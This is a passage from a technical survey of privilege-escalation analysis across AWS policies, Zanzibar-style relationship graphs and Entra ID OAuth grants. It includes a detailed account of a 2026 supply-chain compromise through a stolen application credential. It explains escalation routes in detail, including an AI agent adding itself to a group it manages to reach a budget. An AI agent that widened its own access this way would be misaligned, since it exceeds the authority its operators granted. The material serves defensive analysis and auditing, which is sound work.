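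The two real cases are even weaker evidence of what TAC might miss. They appear to come from an earlier paper, *Fixing Privilege Escalations in Cloud Access Control*, because their sizes exactly match those of two configurations in it. Hu, Wang and colleagues had collected five real configurations for that paper and kept the two in which their own fixed-point method found an escalation. TAC uses nearly the same method, so it was almost certain to find both. If the method had missed an escalation in one of the other three, that configuration would not have been in the test.

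A better test would use attacks that other people have chosen and carried out. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes a suitable set of insecure configurations that a user can deploy in a real AWS account, each with a script that performs the attack.

### Denials, conditions and organisation-wide limits

In TAC's published model, an entity either has a permission or doesn't. The model has no deny statements, conditions or organisation-wide limits, so a customer's real policies must be converted into simple assignments before the analysis starts. Hu and Khurshid don't explain how TAC does this, and both obvious methods cause errors. If TAC ignores denials, it will report paths that AWS would block. If it subtracts denied permissions at the start, it can miss an attacker who later removes the denial, as in the example of the classified files.

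Shevrin and Margalit's model includes denials, organisation-wide limits and *permissions boundaries*, which cap what a user or role can do whatever its other policies allow. The model cannot evaluate some conditions, such as restrictions to certain network addresses. It resolves these in the attacker's favour by treating them as met in allow statements and as unmet in deny statements, so those denials have no effect.

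This is the right choice for an upper bound, but it produces some false positives. For example, the results might include a role that AWS lets the attacker assume only from the office network. Bishop Fox considers conditions the hardest part for any tool outside AWS, because the tool often can't determine facts such as the address a request will come from.

Newer commercial and open-source tools evaluate policies before they search for chains. SpecterOps (2026) states that BloodHound Enterprise considers six kinds of policy, including permissions boundaries and two kinds of organisation-wide limit, when it determines who could perform an action, and then traces that access across accounts. AWSHound, the company's free collector, also evaluates policies before it draws an edge. The resulting graph can be searched for chains while keeping the precision of a single-request check, at least for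 the ten AWS services that SpecterOps lists as covered at launch.

The edges still depend on the policies in force at the time of the scan, so the graph must also include edges for requests that change those policies. BloodHound appears to have some of these. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) says that the graph shows who can use a decryption key and who can give themselves that ability.

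### When permissions only grow

TAC is fast because permissions in its model only grow. Analysts call such a system *monotonic*, and the order of the attacker's steps doesn't matter. The largest real configuration has 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, which makes 709,326 possible assignments. It also has 27,939 flows, so the analysis tracks at most 737,265 yes-or-no facts. Each fact can change only once, from no to yes, so TAC reaches a fixed point after at most that many changes.

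The fixed point also covers attacks of every length. Hu and colleagues explain that every state the attacker could reach leads to the same fixed point. If the attacker doesn't have the target permission there, no earlier state included it. Bounded model checking needs a separate argument to rule out attacks longer than its bound. If facts could change back from yes to no, the order of the steps would matter, and the analysis might have to distinguish up to $2^{737{,}265}$ states.

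Real AWS permissions are not monotonic. Shevrin and Margalit note that an attacker may attach a policy that allows one action and forbids another, or may give up some permissions to gain more later. A fixed-point method can therefore be wrong in two opposite ways.

Suppose an agent's account has one policy with three saved versions, of which only one can be in force.

| Version | What it allows |
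|---|---|
| 1 (in force) | Switch to another version |
| 2 | Read an encrypted backup |
| 3 | Use the decryption key |

The agent can switch to version 2 or version 3, but it cannot switch again from either one, so it can never both read the backup and use the key. A method that only adds permissions would combine all three versions and report that the agent can read the decrypted backup. This is a false positive, but the result is still a valid upper bound on what the agent can reach.

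The attack on the classified files causes the opposite error. The attacker gains access by deleting the bucket's deny statement. A method that treats denials as permanent finds no flow to the files and wrongly reports them as safe.

Ignoring all denials would remove this error and keep the method fast, but the reachable set could be far too large, because many companies rely on organisation-wide denials to keep ordinary accounts away from sensitive operations. An analyst could instead start with every denial in force, compute the fixed point, drop each denial that a principal in the reachable set could remove, and repeat the last two steps until there are no more denials to drop. This procedure is also monotonic, because it never restores a denial. In the example of the classified files, the new role can delete the bucket's policy, so the procedure would drop that policy's denial and report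 that the attacker can read the files. A denial that only a separate, unreachable account can change would stay in force.

If the rules include every way to gain a permission or remove a denial, the result is a true upper bound on what a credential can reach. But AWS lets principals create roles, and a fixed-point argument needs a finite list of entities. The analyst would have to add stand-ins for roles that an attacker could create, much as Shevrin and Margalit reserve space for new resources. Model checking could then test which of the paths reported by the faster method still work when requests can also remove permissions.

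### Repairing a configuration automatically

Hu and colleagues built a program, IAMPERE, that searches for the smallest change that makes a configuration safe. It can withdraw a permission from an entity or close an open flow. Let $s$ be the configuration, $t$ a set of such removals, called a *patch*, and $R(s,t)$ the configuration that results. The program looks for

$$t_{\min} = \arg\min_t |t| \quad \text{such that } R(s,t) \text{ is safe}$$

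For this problem, IAMPERE uses a *MaxSAT* solver, which finds a solution that satisfies every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as possible. The hard constraints require that the attacker never obtains the target permission within $k$ steps. Each soft constraint is to keep one existing permission or flow, so the solver removes as few of them as possible.

Since the hard constraints cover only $k$ steps, a longer attack could survive the repair. IAMPERE therefore runs a fixed-point check on each repaired configuration. If the check finds an attack, the program increases $k$ and solves the problem again. The final patch blocks attacks of every length in the model, but it does not protect against types of flow that the model leaves out.

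For the Capital One example, the smallest patch removes both the flow from the machine role to the virtual machine and the machine's permission to assume the storage role. In a real account, an administrator would create a new role for the machine with all its previous permissions except that one. Other users of the machine role would be unaffected.

Tools that tighten individual policies don't address the same problem. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues) describes how AWS can generate a more restrictive version of a given policy. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) uses SMT formulas to measure and repair policies that allow too much. In the Capital One example, the storage role's policy may have been right, because some program presumably had to read the records. The mistake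 was letting the machine role assume the storage role.

The MaxSAT solver alone cannot handle large configurations, so IAMPERE uses a neural network to predict which removals belong in a small patch. It applies the most likely removals until the configuration is safe, then uses the solver to undo as many as possible while keeping the configuration safe. The table shows how many of 1,000 synthetic configurations each method repaired within ten minutes. IAM-Deescalate is an earlier tool built on PMapper's graph.

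| Method | Repaired |
|---|---|
| IAM-Deescalate | 216 |
| MaxSAT solver alone | 335 |
| Neural network alone | 525 |
| IAMPERE (both) | 576 |

The patch-size figures might make IAMPERE's lead over the neural network look larger than it is, because in about 220 of the 576 repairs the solver timed out and the program returned the network's rough patch.

IAMPERE repaired one of the two real configurations in 20 minutes by removing about 0.5% of the permissions and flows in the model. On the other, it used its full two hours and removed 89%. Hu and colleagues count the second repair as a success because they accept any patch that removes less than everything. An account that lost 89% of its permissions would probably stop working, so only the first repair is useful.

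The soft constraints also weight every permission equally, although losing one may be harmless and losing another may halt a company's work. An organisation could make the permissions that an agent needs into hard constraints. The solver would then find a repair that keeps them, or prove that the model has none. In the build example from the first section, the agent has to keep its permission to edit the build script, so a repair would have to stop the build service from taking on the deployment role or reduce what that role can do.

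## Relationship-based authorization as graph reachability

The tools for directories and clouds reconstruct a graph from permission lists, policies and scans, and they can miss edges. Some applications instead store their permissions as a graph and decide each request by searching it, a design known as *relationship-based access control*. The best-known example is Zanzibar, which Google built for services such as Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube. Anyone who can read its stored data has the same graph the system uses, so they can work out exactly what a credential may do now. It is harder to work out what the credential's holder could do by changing the graph.

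### Tuples and rewrite rules

Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe a database of *relationship tuples*. Each tuple records that a subject has a certain relation to an object, for example that Alice is a member of the Engineering group. The subject can also be a set, such as every member of a group, so groups can contain other groups. Suppose a company has an AI agent that keeps its product roadmap up to date, and stores six tuples:

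| Object | Relation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering group | Member | Alice |
| Staff group | Member | Every member of Engineering |
| Plans folder | Viewer | Every member of Staff |
| Roadmap | Parent | Plans folder |
| Budget | Parent | Plans folder |
| Roadmap | Editor | Agent |

The two parent tuples only record which folder each document is in. They affect access through *rewrite rules*, which derive one relation from another for every object of a type. The company has two such rules: an editor of a document can also view it, and a viewer of a folder can view the documents inside. The viewers of a document $d$ are then

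$$\text{viewer}(d) = \text{direct}(d) \,\cup\, \text{editor}(d) \,\cup\, \text{viewer}(\text{parent}(d))$$

where $\text{direct}(d)$ contains anyone whom a tuple names as a viewer of $d$. Without rewrite rules, the company would have to store extra tuples for every document and update them all whenever its policy changed.

### Checking one document and listing them all

To check whether Alice can view the roadmap, Zanzibar starts at the document and works back towards her. No tuple names her as a viewer, and the only editor is the agent. The roadmap's parent is the Plans folder, whose viewers are the members of Staff. Staff includes the members of Engineering, and Alice is in Engineering, so she can view the roadmap.

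The procedure is recursive. Let $S$ be a set such as "members of Staff", and let $(S,x) \in T$ mean that a stored tuple puts $x$ into $S$. Leaving rewrite rules aside, a user $u$ belongs to $S$ under this condition:

$$\text{Check}(u,S) \iff (S,u)\in T \;\lor\; \exists S' : (S,S')\in T \land \text{Check}(u,S')$$

The reverse search finds what the agent can view by starting at the agent and following tuples in the other direction. The agent is an editor of the roadmap and therefore a viewer, and no other tuple mentions the agent, so the search returns only the roadmap. For Alice, the same search goes through Engineering, then Staff, then the Plans folder, and returns both documents.

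A check is usually fast because it looks only at tuples that lead to one object, and it can stop as soon as it finds the user. Zanzibar also stores its tuples in order of object, so it can fetch all the tuples for one document together. A reverse listing has to find every object the user can access, so it can't stop early. If the Plans folder held a million documents, checking one of them for Alice would take no more steps than before, but the list of what she can view would have a million entries. The interface Pang and colleagues describe includes a query for everyone who can access an object, but none for everything a user can access. Google's services build their own search indexes instead, and a single search in Drive can require hundreds of checks.

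Groups nested many levels deep can make even a check slow. For these, Zanzibar keeps an index called Leopard, which stores the groups $D(u)$ that each user belongs to directly and the groups $N(g)$ nested at any depth inside each group $g$, which for this purpose include $g$ itself. The user belongs to $g$ exactly when the two sets overlap:

$$D(u) \cap N(g) \neq \varnothing$$

Alice is a direct member of only Engineering, but Engineering is nested inside Staff, so she also belongs to Staff. Leopard answers half of its queries in under 150 microseconds, but adding or deleting a single tuple can require tens of thousands of changes to the index.

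At the time of the paper, Zanzibar stored over two trillion tuples and answered more than ten million queries a second. At the busiest times during one week in December 2018, half of the checks that could use data at least ten seconds old finished within about 3 milliseconds, 95% within 11 and 99.9% within 93.

### Revoking access

Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in more than 30 places, and a copy may be out of date. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's viewers and then asks Charlie to add something confidential. If a permission check used a copy without the removal, Bob could read the new text.

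Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a *zookie*. When Charlie saves the document, the application obtains a zookie that encodes a time later than every earlier permission change, and stores it with the new text. The application sends the zookie with each later check, and Zanzibar must use permission data at least that recent, which includes Bob's removal.

This protects new content. If nobody edits the document after the removal, a check with the older zookie may still use older data, so Bob might briefly still be able to read the unchanged document. An application that needs to cut off an agent immediately can use the zookie that Zanzibar returns for the removal.

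### Reverse queries in open-source systems

OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source systems that follow Zanzibar's design, and both offer the reverse listing that Zanzibar's published interface lacks. According to OpenFGA's *Relationship Queries*, its ListObjects query returns the objects of one type to which a user has a given relation. By default, it stops after three seconds or 1,000 results. In the documentation's examples, the response contains only the list, with nothing to indicate whether it is complete. A streaming version has no limit on the number of results, but OpenFGA notes that the time limit still applies.

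SpiceDB has a similar query called LookupResources. *LookupSubjects and SpiceDB v1.12.0* (Schorr, 2022) introduced its counterpart, which finds every subject that can reach a given resource and is useful for audits. Vulners' vulnerability database entry *SpiceDB* describes a flaw that made LookupResources omit results under certain combinations of rules. The listing query in a third system, Ory Keto, does not look inside groups, and Ory warns that working around this can slow the service for everyone.

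The defaults suit a web page that shows a user their documents, since a page rarely needs more than 1,000. They are dangerous for anyone deciding what an agent can reach, because a truncated list looks complete. An analyst could instead export the tuples with OpenFGA's Read query and search them offline with no time limit. This should be practical for most applications, since the median *namespace* in Zanzibar (the data for one type of object) had only about 15,000 tuples, although the largest had a trillion.

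### Union, intersection and exclusion

So far, each rule has offered alternative ways to gain access. Rules can also combine sets in ways that ordinary paths do not represent.

| Operation | Example of who can view the budget | Effect of adding a tuple |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Staff or auditors | Can only give access |
| Intersection | Staff who are also auditors | Can only give access |
| Exclusion | Staff who are not contractors | Can give or remove access |

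A union corresponds to ordinary reachability, since any one path is enough. An intersection needs a path through each of the sets, much as BloodHound requires two replication permissions before it draws an edge. The search can handle this by continuing past an intersection only after it has found all the required paths.

With exclusion, the search must also show that a particular path does not exist. Suppose the company adopts the exclusion rule in the table and then adds every member of Engineering to the contractors. Alice loses access to the budget even though her path through Staff remains. A search that only followed paths would wrongly report that she can view it.

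Exclusion also lets a user gain access by deleting a tuple. If Alice can edit the list of contractors, she can remove Engineering from it and view the budget again. An analyst who wants an upper bound therefore has to ignore any exclusion that the credential's holder could remove, as with removable denials in cloud policies. The computed set may also be too large if the analyst's copy lacks a tuple about contractors, whereas a missing group membership usually makes it too small.

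OpenFGA has had to restrict some queries for this reason. Nix explains in *OpenFGA's Move to Weighted Graph Resolution* that under its new method for answering queries, a check on a whole group or on "everyone" will return an error if the rule contains an exclusion. To answer such a check, OpenFGA would have to confirm that the rule excludes none of those people. It can still check each person separately.

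### Cycles and depth limits

If the Engineering group is a member of Staff and Staff is also a member of Engineering, the tuples form a loop. The loop is harmless in a graph with only unions, because a search can skip any node it has already visited.

SpiceDB deliberately does not keep such a record. *Cyclical Relationships and Traversal Limits*, from AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB, gives memory and network overhead as one reason. A check continues until it finds the user, or returns an error if it reaches the default limit of 50 steps first. Since it stops when it finds the user, the same loop can cause an error for one person and go unnoticed for another. A very long chain of nested folders causes the same error without any loop.

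An application will presumably refuse access after an error, but an analyst should not treat the error as proof that no path exists. Access may become possible as soon as an administrator raises the limit or shortens the chain.

AuthZed's other reason is that loops can make exclusion contradictory. In its example, Tom is in a group whose members also belong to a second group, unless they are on a ban list. The ban list contains every member of the second group. If Tom is a member of the second group, he is banned and so not a member, but if he is not a member, he is not banned and so is a member.

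OpenFGA's new method addresses this by rejecting rules that mix recursion with intersection or exclusion when a developer saves them. Nix recommends splitting such a rule in two. The first part computes all the memberships using only unions, and the second subtracts the blocked users. The new method also drops OpenFGA's old depth limit of 25, which was a poor guide to how much work a check takes because a shallow graph with many branches can take more than a long chain. Auth0, which sells a hosted version, switched its checks to the new method in June 2026. The open-source version accepts older models for now.

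### Who may change the graph

All these queries evaluate the current tuples. The agent's authority also depends on which tuples it could write and whether it could change the rules. In Zanzibar, applications write tuples on behalf of their users, so each application largely decides who may share something.

Suppose the company makes the agent a manager of Engineering so that it can help with new employees. In this application, a group's managers may add members. A reverse listing for the agent still returns only the roadmap, because no rule makes a manager a member. But the agent can write a tuple that adds itself to Engineering, which also makes it a member of Staff.

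| Tuples in force | What the agent can view |
|---|---|
| The original six, plus "the agent manages Engineering" | Roadmap |
| The same seven, plus "the agent is a member of Engineering" | Roadmap, budget |

The agent will also be able to view anything that a colleague later puts in the Plans folder. Finding this takes a closure over changes to the graph as well as paths through it. Let $T_0$ be the present tuples and $W(T)$ the tuples that the agent may write when the stored tuples are $T$. The analyst computes

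$$T_{i+1} = T_i \cup W(T_i)$$

until nothing new appears, then lists what the agent can view. If every rule uses only unions and intersections, including the rules about who may write, access can only grow, as in TAC's model, and the result covers everything that the agent could reach by adding tuples.

If Alice, rather than the agent, manages Engineering, the agent can join only if she adds it, perhaps at its request. The analyst then has to decide whether to trust her, as in the safety question. Counting everything any colleague could share would give an upper bound on what the agent can reach, but in a company where people may share their own documents, that bound would include nearly every document.

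Changes to the rules are even more powerful. Pang and colleagues mention as an advantage that Google's cloud platform can change how permissions pass down its hierarchy without updating large numbers of tuples. In the same way, anyone who can edit the company's rules could make every manager of a group a member of it, which would give the agent access to the budget without any change to the tuples. An application's credential for writing tuples needs similar care, because its holder could bypass the application's sharing rules.

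### Formal models

The theory of these systems is older than Zanzibar. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, took the way social networks control access and generalised it to fields such as health care. In Fong's model, a policy describes how the owner of a resource must be related to the person requesting it. For example, the policy

$$\langle \text{friend} \rangle \langle \text{friend} \rangle\, a$$

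admits a person $a$ whom one can reach from the owner by following two friend relationships. The formula fixes the number of steps, so a check is a search of limited depth.

Fong points out that such a policy delegates trust, because the owner's friends decide who gets access. In the paper's medical example, a patient, Bob, consents to treatment by a family doctor, Zoe, who can then read his records. If Zoe refers him to a cardiologist, the cardiologist can also read them without Bob's express consent. Zoe's authority is broader than her permission to read the records, because it includes deciding who else can read them.

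The model also describes how the graph can change. Users can add or remove relationships, and they can create or remove a *context*, such as one medical case. When a context is removed, its relationships end too. Fong calls these rules an upper bound on the changes that a real system would allow. The model does not record who makes a change or specify who is allowed to make one, although Fong suggests that the same kind of policy could govern changes.

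Much of the later work made the policy language more expressive. *Relationship-Based Access Control* (2012) replaced Fong's logic with hybrid logic, an extension that can describe relationships the original could not. *A Datalog Framework for Modeling Relationship-based Access Control Policies* writes policies in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from rules, and adds denials and time limits. *Path Conditions and Principal Matching* (2014) extended the approach well beyond social networks but left the rules for managing the graph to future work.

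*Generalized Mining of Relationship-Based Access Control* (Iyer and Masoumzadeh, 2019) presents a method for inferring the policies that govern changes to a graph from lower-level authorization data, and describes it as the first of its kind. An analyst needs such policies to compute $W(T)$, but the accuracy of an inferred policy depends on the data. If the data never show a manager adding themselves to a group, for example, the inferred policy might wrongly forbid it.

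### Use with AI agents

OpenFGA now recommends using its system to record which agents may use which tools. A gateway between the agents and the tools can then check each call before it goes through. Sometimes the decision depends on the details of the call, such as when an agent may post to only one Slack channel. An experimental feature called Dynamic Conditions lets a developer attach such a restriction to a tuple.

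As with cloud policies, an analyst who wants an upper bound must assume that every condition on a grant will hold. Conditions have also caused errors. Vulners' *CVE-2026-41131 OpenFGA has Improper Policy Enforcement* records that, in some cases involving conditions and caching, OpenFGA versions before 1.14.1 could reuse the answer to one check for a different one, which an exact analysis of the tuples would not have revealed.

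Several 2026 papers use relationship graphs as one part of a larger design for controlling agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses systems like Zanzibar to look up each principal's "base authority", and handles delegation between agents separately at run time. Base authority here is a set of current permissions, so it would not include the budget the agent can reach by adding itself to Engineering. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) builds delegation and scope limits into OpenFGA's model. It assumes the graph has no loops, so an operator who relied on its results would have to keep loops out of the data.

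*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists cases that Zanzibar and its descendants do not natively handle. In one, an agent is allowed to read each of several sources, but derives output from a combination that might not be authorized. A related problem arises even with a single source. If the agent can view the budget and edit a document that a supplier can read, it can copy the figures into that document. The supplier then knows the budget, but no tuple has changed, and a check would still correctly report that the supplier cannot view the original.

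*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that relationships cannot express whether a sequence of permitted steps stays within an approved purpose. It recommends combining relationships with controls on where private data may flow and with narrow, short-lived capabilities for each delegated task. A flow control could stop the agent from copying the budget into the supplier's document. A capability for editing only the roadmap would keep the agent out of the budget, as long as the agent did not keep its right to manage Engineering.

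## OAuth grants and service principals as sources of hidden authority

In Microsoft's cloud, an employee can give an application access by clicking Accept in a dialog box. The application may belong to another company, and its access can last for years. The dialog is part of OAuth, a standard that lets an application use somebody's data without learning their password. AI agents often get access this way.

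### What an approval creates

Suppose a company wants to try an AI assistant that summarises email. Bea, an employee, signs in on the assistant's website with her work account. Entra ID shows her the permissions the assistant requests, such as reading her mail, and she accepts. Entra ID then creates a service principal for the assistant in the company's tenant, unless one already exists, and stores a consent record that links Bea, the assistant and the permissions she accepted. As *Consent and Compromise* (Bernard, 2025) describes, the assistant then receives an authorization code, exchanges it for an access token and presents the token to the mail service.

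An access token usually expires after about an hour, but the consent record stays until somebody removes it. The assistant normally also receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens long after Bea has closed her browser. Changing her password often doesn't end this access, because the assistant never had the password.

Bea approved a *delegated permission*, which lets the assistant act for her within her own access. An *application permission* belongs to the assistant itself and works when no user is present. Let $G$ be the access that the approved permissions describe and $U$ the signed-in user's own access. The assistant can then use

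$$\text{delegated: } G \cap U \qquad\qquad \text{application: } G$$

The same permission to read mail can therefore cover one mailbox or all of them.

| Kind of approval | Who can give it | Mailboxes the assistant can read |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, for one user | Bea, if company policy allows it | Bea's |
| Delegated, for the whole tenant | An administrator | Those of every employee who signs in to the assistant |
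| Application | An administrator | All 40, unless an administrator restricts it |

An administrator can easily approve an application for the whole tenant by accident. Virtualization Review's *The Threat Lurking in Your Entra Directory* (2025) shows that this option appears in the ordinary consent dialog when an administrator signs in to a new application. For a long time, the default settings also let employees approve lower-risk permissions to their own data.

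The risk of a delegated permission depends on who signs in, because the application can do no more than that user can. With delegated permission to change the directory, the assistant can do almost nothing when Bea signs in but a great deal when an administrator does. To get an upper bound on the application's reach, an analyst has to assume, as with BloodHound's session edges, that the most powerful person who could use it eventually will.

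### Registrations and service principals

A vendor that sells an application to many companies describes it once, in an *application registration* in the vendor's tenant. Each customer's tenant gets its own service principal for the application. Sophos' *Abusing Azure Application Credentials to Attack Supply Chains* explains that a tenant has only one service principal per application and that every tenant creates it from the same template.

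| | Application registration | Service principal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The vendor's tenant | Each customer's tenant |
| Number | One | One per customer |
| Contents | The application's description and, usually, its credentials | The permissions and roles that the customer granted |
| Who can change it | The vendor's administrators and the application's owners | The customer's administrators and the service principal's owners |

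A credential on the application's registration, typically a secret or a certificate, works in every tenant that has a service principal for the application. An administrator can also add a credential directly to a service principal, but it works only in that service principal's tenant. The customer can disable the service principal or revoke its permissions, but has no control over the vendor's credential on the registration.

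Let $c$ be a credential on the registration, let $s_i$ be the application's service principal in tenant $i$, and let $R_i(s_i)$ be everything that service principal can reach there. The credential's reachable set is at least

$$R(c) = \bigcup_i R_i(s_i)$$

Each customer can compute what a vendor's application can reach in that customer's tenant. The vendor knows which tenants have approved the application but normally doesn't have their attack graphs, so usually nobody can compute everything the application can reach across all of them.

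### Why reviews miss this authority

Most access reviews start with people and groups. Application permissions are separate from group memberships and directory roles, so a service principal can be as powerful as an administrator without appearing in any list of administrators. For example, an application with permission to assign directory roles can make itself a Global Administrator, the role that controls the whole tenant.

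Ownership is also easy to overlook, because the owner of a registration can add a credential to it without holding any administrative role. Suppose a developer registered a reporting tool and an administrator later gave it permission to read every file. The developer doesn't have that permission, but can create a new secret for the tool, sign in as the tool and read the files. An AI agent working through the developer's account can reach the files the same way.

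Rules that protect human accounts may not apply to applications. Many companies use Entra ID's Conditional Access, which can require a second login factor or accept sign-ins only from certain networks. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) warns that these policies do not cover sign-ins by applications from another organisation's tenant. A customer cannot, for instance, restrict such an application to the vendor's network addresses.

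Finding out who approved an application is one of the challenges Microsoft lists for securing service principals, and it supplies a script for finding applications that came from other tenants. *Auditing Application Permissions in Microsoft Entra ID*, from the security company Quarkslab, argues that permissions in a large tenant pass along too many indirect routes to trace by hand. Quarkslab also published a free tool, QAZPT, that computes effective permissions and draws them as a graph.

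### Which edges the graph tools draw

SpecterOps' *Azure Privilege Escalation via Service Principal Abuse* (2021) models applications as nodes in an attack graph. An application resides in a tenant, so whoever controls the tenant controls the application. The application authenticates through its service principal. BloodHound has edges from an application to its service principal, from owners and certain administrators to the applications they can add credentials to, and from a service principal to the roles and objects it has permission to change.

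A collector reads one tenant at a time, however, and the evidence for a path from a vendor is spread over two.

| Step in the path | Where the evidence is | Can a scan of the customer's tenant find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody obtains the vendor's key | The vendor's systems | No |
| An owner adds a new key to the registration | The vendor's tenant | No |
| The registration controls the service principal | The customer's tenant | Yes |
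| The service principal can change roles, groups or other applications | The customer's tenant | Yes |
| The service principal can read mail and files | The customer's tenant | Yes, but only as a permission |

BloodHound's searches follow only edges that give control, so an application that can read all of a company's mail but change nothing may have no outgoing edges. Its authority is still large, because mailboxes contain contracts, passwords and links for resetting accounts on other services. Delegated permissions are also hard to represent as fixed edges, because the access they give depends on who signs in next.

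How much these gaps matter depends on the question. If a company only wants to know what an application could do inside its tenant, a scan of that tenant contains most of the evidence. To find out who could do those things, the company also needs evidence from the vendor's side.

### The ConnectWise compromise

In October 2026 attackers used a stolen key to enter many organisations through an application those organisations had approved. The application was Cloud Backup (formerly SkyKick), a product of ConnectWise, which sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run computer systems for smaller companies. Cloud Backup copies email, files and Teams chats so that customers can recover their data after accidents or ransomware. Zorz (2026) explains in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* that an administrator at each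 customer grants the application broad permissions, which it then uses with nobody signed in. Most of this access is hard to avoid, because a backup service has to read everything it copies and needs write access to restore it.

*Principal Problems* (Robinson, 2026) uses the ConnectWise breach to explain the difference between application registrations and service principals. The stolen credential belonged to the registration, so it worked in every tenant that had approved the application. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), the credential was in ConnectWise's own tenant, and no customer could have created it or prevented its theft.

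Much of the evidence comes from Huntress, a security company that monitors smaller businesses for intrusions.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–14 October | Somebody tries to guess passwords at four law firms, without success |
| 15 October, 03:44 | In one tenant, a ConnectWise application makes itself a Global Administrator |
| 15 October, 06:13–08:34 | Somebody uses the stolen credential to sign in to customers' tenants, from the same network address as the password guessing |
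| 16 October | ConnectWise publishes its first advisory |
| 17 October | ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup and two related services |
| 21 October | ConnectWise begins to restore the services |

The sign-ins on 15 October came a few seconds apart and in a fixed order, which suggested to Huntress that a script was working through a list. They also came from a hosting company's address instead of the Microsoft cloud addresses that the application normally uses. A rule limiting the application to its usual addresses would have blocked them, but Compass Security says customers cannot apply such a rule to another organisation's application.

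A stolen key gives no access to a tenant that never approved the application. On the same day, the attackers also tried 16 tenants belonging to organisations that work on policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) quotes Huntress as saying that most of these organisations did not use ConnectWise products. All the attempts failed, and those on tenants without the application's service principal failed for that reason.

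#### How many tenants

News reports gave very different numbers for the size of the attack, because they counted different things.

| Tenants | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 162 | Unauthorised sign-ins that Huntress had confirmed by 19:00 UTC on 16 October |
| 173 | A slightly later count of sign-ins |
| Over 1,000 | Tenants where Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure, including failed attempts |
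| Over 300 | The part of those 1,000 where a sign-in appeared to succeed |
| Over 2,250 | Tenants where Microsoft said the attackers had attempted to sign in |

The figure of 173 comes from Capstone Technologies Group's *UNC7017 Uses Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In*. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, reports the three largest counts. A Huntress analyst told Burke that the application was missing from some of the 300 tenants, so an apparent success did not always mean access. Microsoft did not disclose how many of the 2,250 attempts it counted succeeded, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) states that the number does not represent confirmed breaches. Security Buzz's headline, *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026), probably overstates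 the damage for the same reason.

The best-supported count of tenants the attackers entered is 162, but this is a minimum because Huntress can see only its own customers and was still counting. Nobody has published a reliable total, but the true number is probably higher and may be well above 300.

A sign-in also doesn't prove that attackers took data. Huntress examined one tenant's audit log in detail and found no sign that the attackers had opened mail or files. But IntelFusions notes that reading the directory through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use for Microsoft 365 data, leaves no audit trail. ConnectWise found no sign of damage to its stored backups, but that finding doesn't cover the customers' live mailboxes.

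#### Five minutes in one tenant

The clearest example of escalation happened in one customer's tenant. At 03:44 UTC on 15 October, ConnectWise's Cloud Management application for Microsoft Teams added itself to the Global Administrator role. A script then added new secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications: a tool that managed service providers use to run their clients' systems, and Huntress's security product. The sequence took about five minutes.

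| Step | What the holder gains |
|---|---|
| Control the Cloud Management application | Its existing permissions |
| Add the application to the Global Administrator role | The whole tenant |
| Add secrets to two other applications | Two new ways to sign in, independent of ConnectWise |

An application can add itself to that role only if someone has already given it permission to assign roles. The application could therefore reach the whole tenant before the attack began, and a search of the attack graph could have found this path, which is only one edge long. The new secrets may extend the path. IntelFusions points out that a secret on a service provider's management tool could lead to that provider's other clients.

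Huntress warned that the activity in these five minutes may not belong to the main campaign. It came about two and a half hours before the first sign-ins from the hosting company's address, and the log recorded no source address for it. Decipher attributes it to the same attackers and describes more than one such case, but gives no evidence connecting the two phases. The timing makes a link likely, though a second intruder or somebody else with access to ConnectWise's systems could also have been responsible for the earlier activity.

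Similar entries in other tenants were probably harmless. In roughly 50 organisations, Huntress saw ConnectWise's Cloud Management applications give themselves administrator roles, mostly for the email system. Zorz reports that the software signature matched ConnectWise's own programs, which suggests routine automation, although ConnectWise had not confirmed it. If it was routine, the product regularly increased its own privileges in customers' tenants. A customer who reviewed only the roles its administrators had assigned would have missed the ones the applications gave themselves.

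#### Revoking the key

ConnectWise revoked the certificates and shared credentials behind Cloud Backup, so they stopped working in every tenant at once, but this did not undo any changes the attackers had already made. In a statement quoted by Decipher, Microsoft said the attackers had probably abused permissions such as `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which lets an application change much of the directory, including ordinary group memberships. They had also tried to add their own credentials to the application's service principals in customers' tenants.

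| Credential | Does it still work after ConnectWise revokes its own? | Does it still work after the customer disables the ConnectWise application? |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise's own key | No | No |
| New key on the service principal for the ConnectWise application | Yes | No |
| New secret on a different application | Yes | Yes |

Each customer therefore had to search its other applications for new secrets, even if it had disabled the ConnectWise application. IntelFusions advised customers to disable that application instead of deleting it, because deletion would also remove their consent. Even so, ConnectWise required its partners to grant access again, which took five to ten minutes per tenant according to *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026). For a provider with 200 clients, that is 17 to 33 hours of work.

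Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group used an AI-driven attack framework. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says its data is consistent with this and describes scripted tools that an operator steered. The framework sped up the attack, but the access came from approvals customers had already given.

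### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

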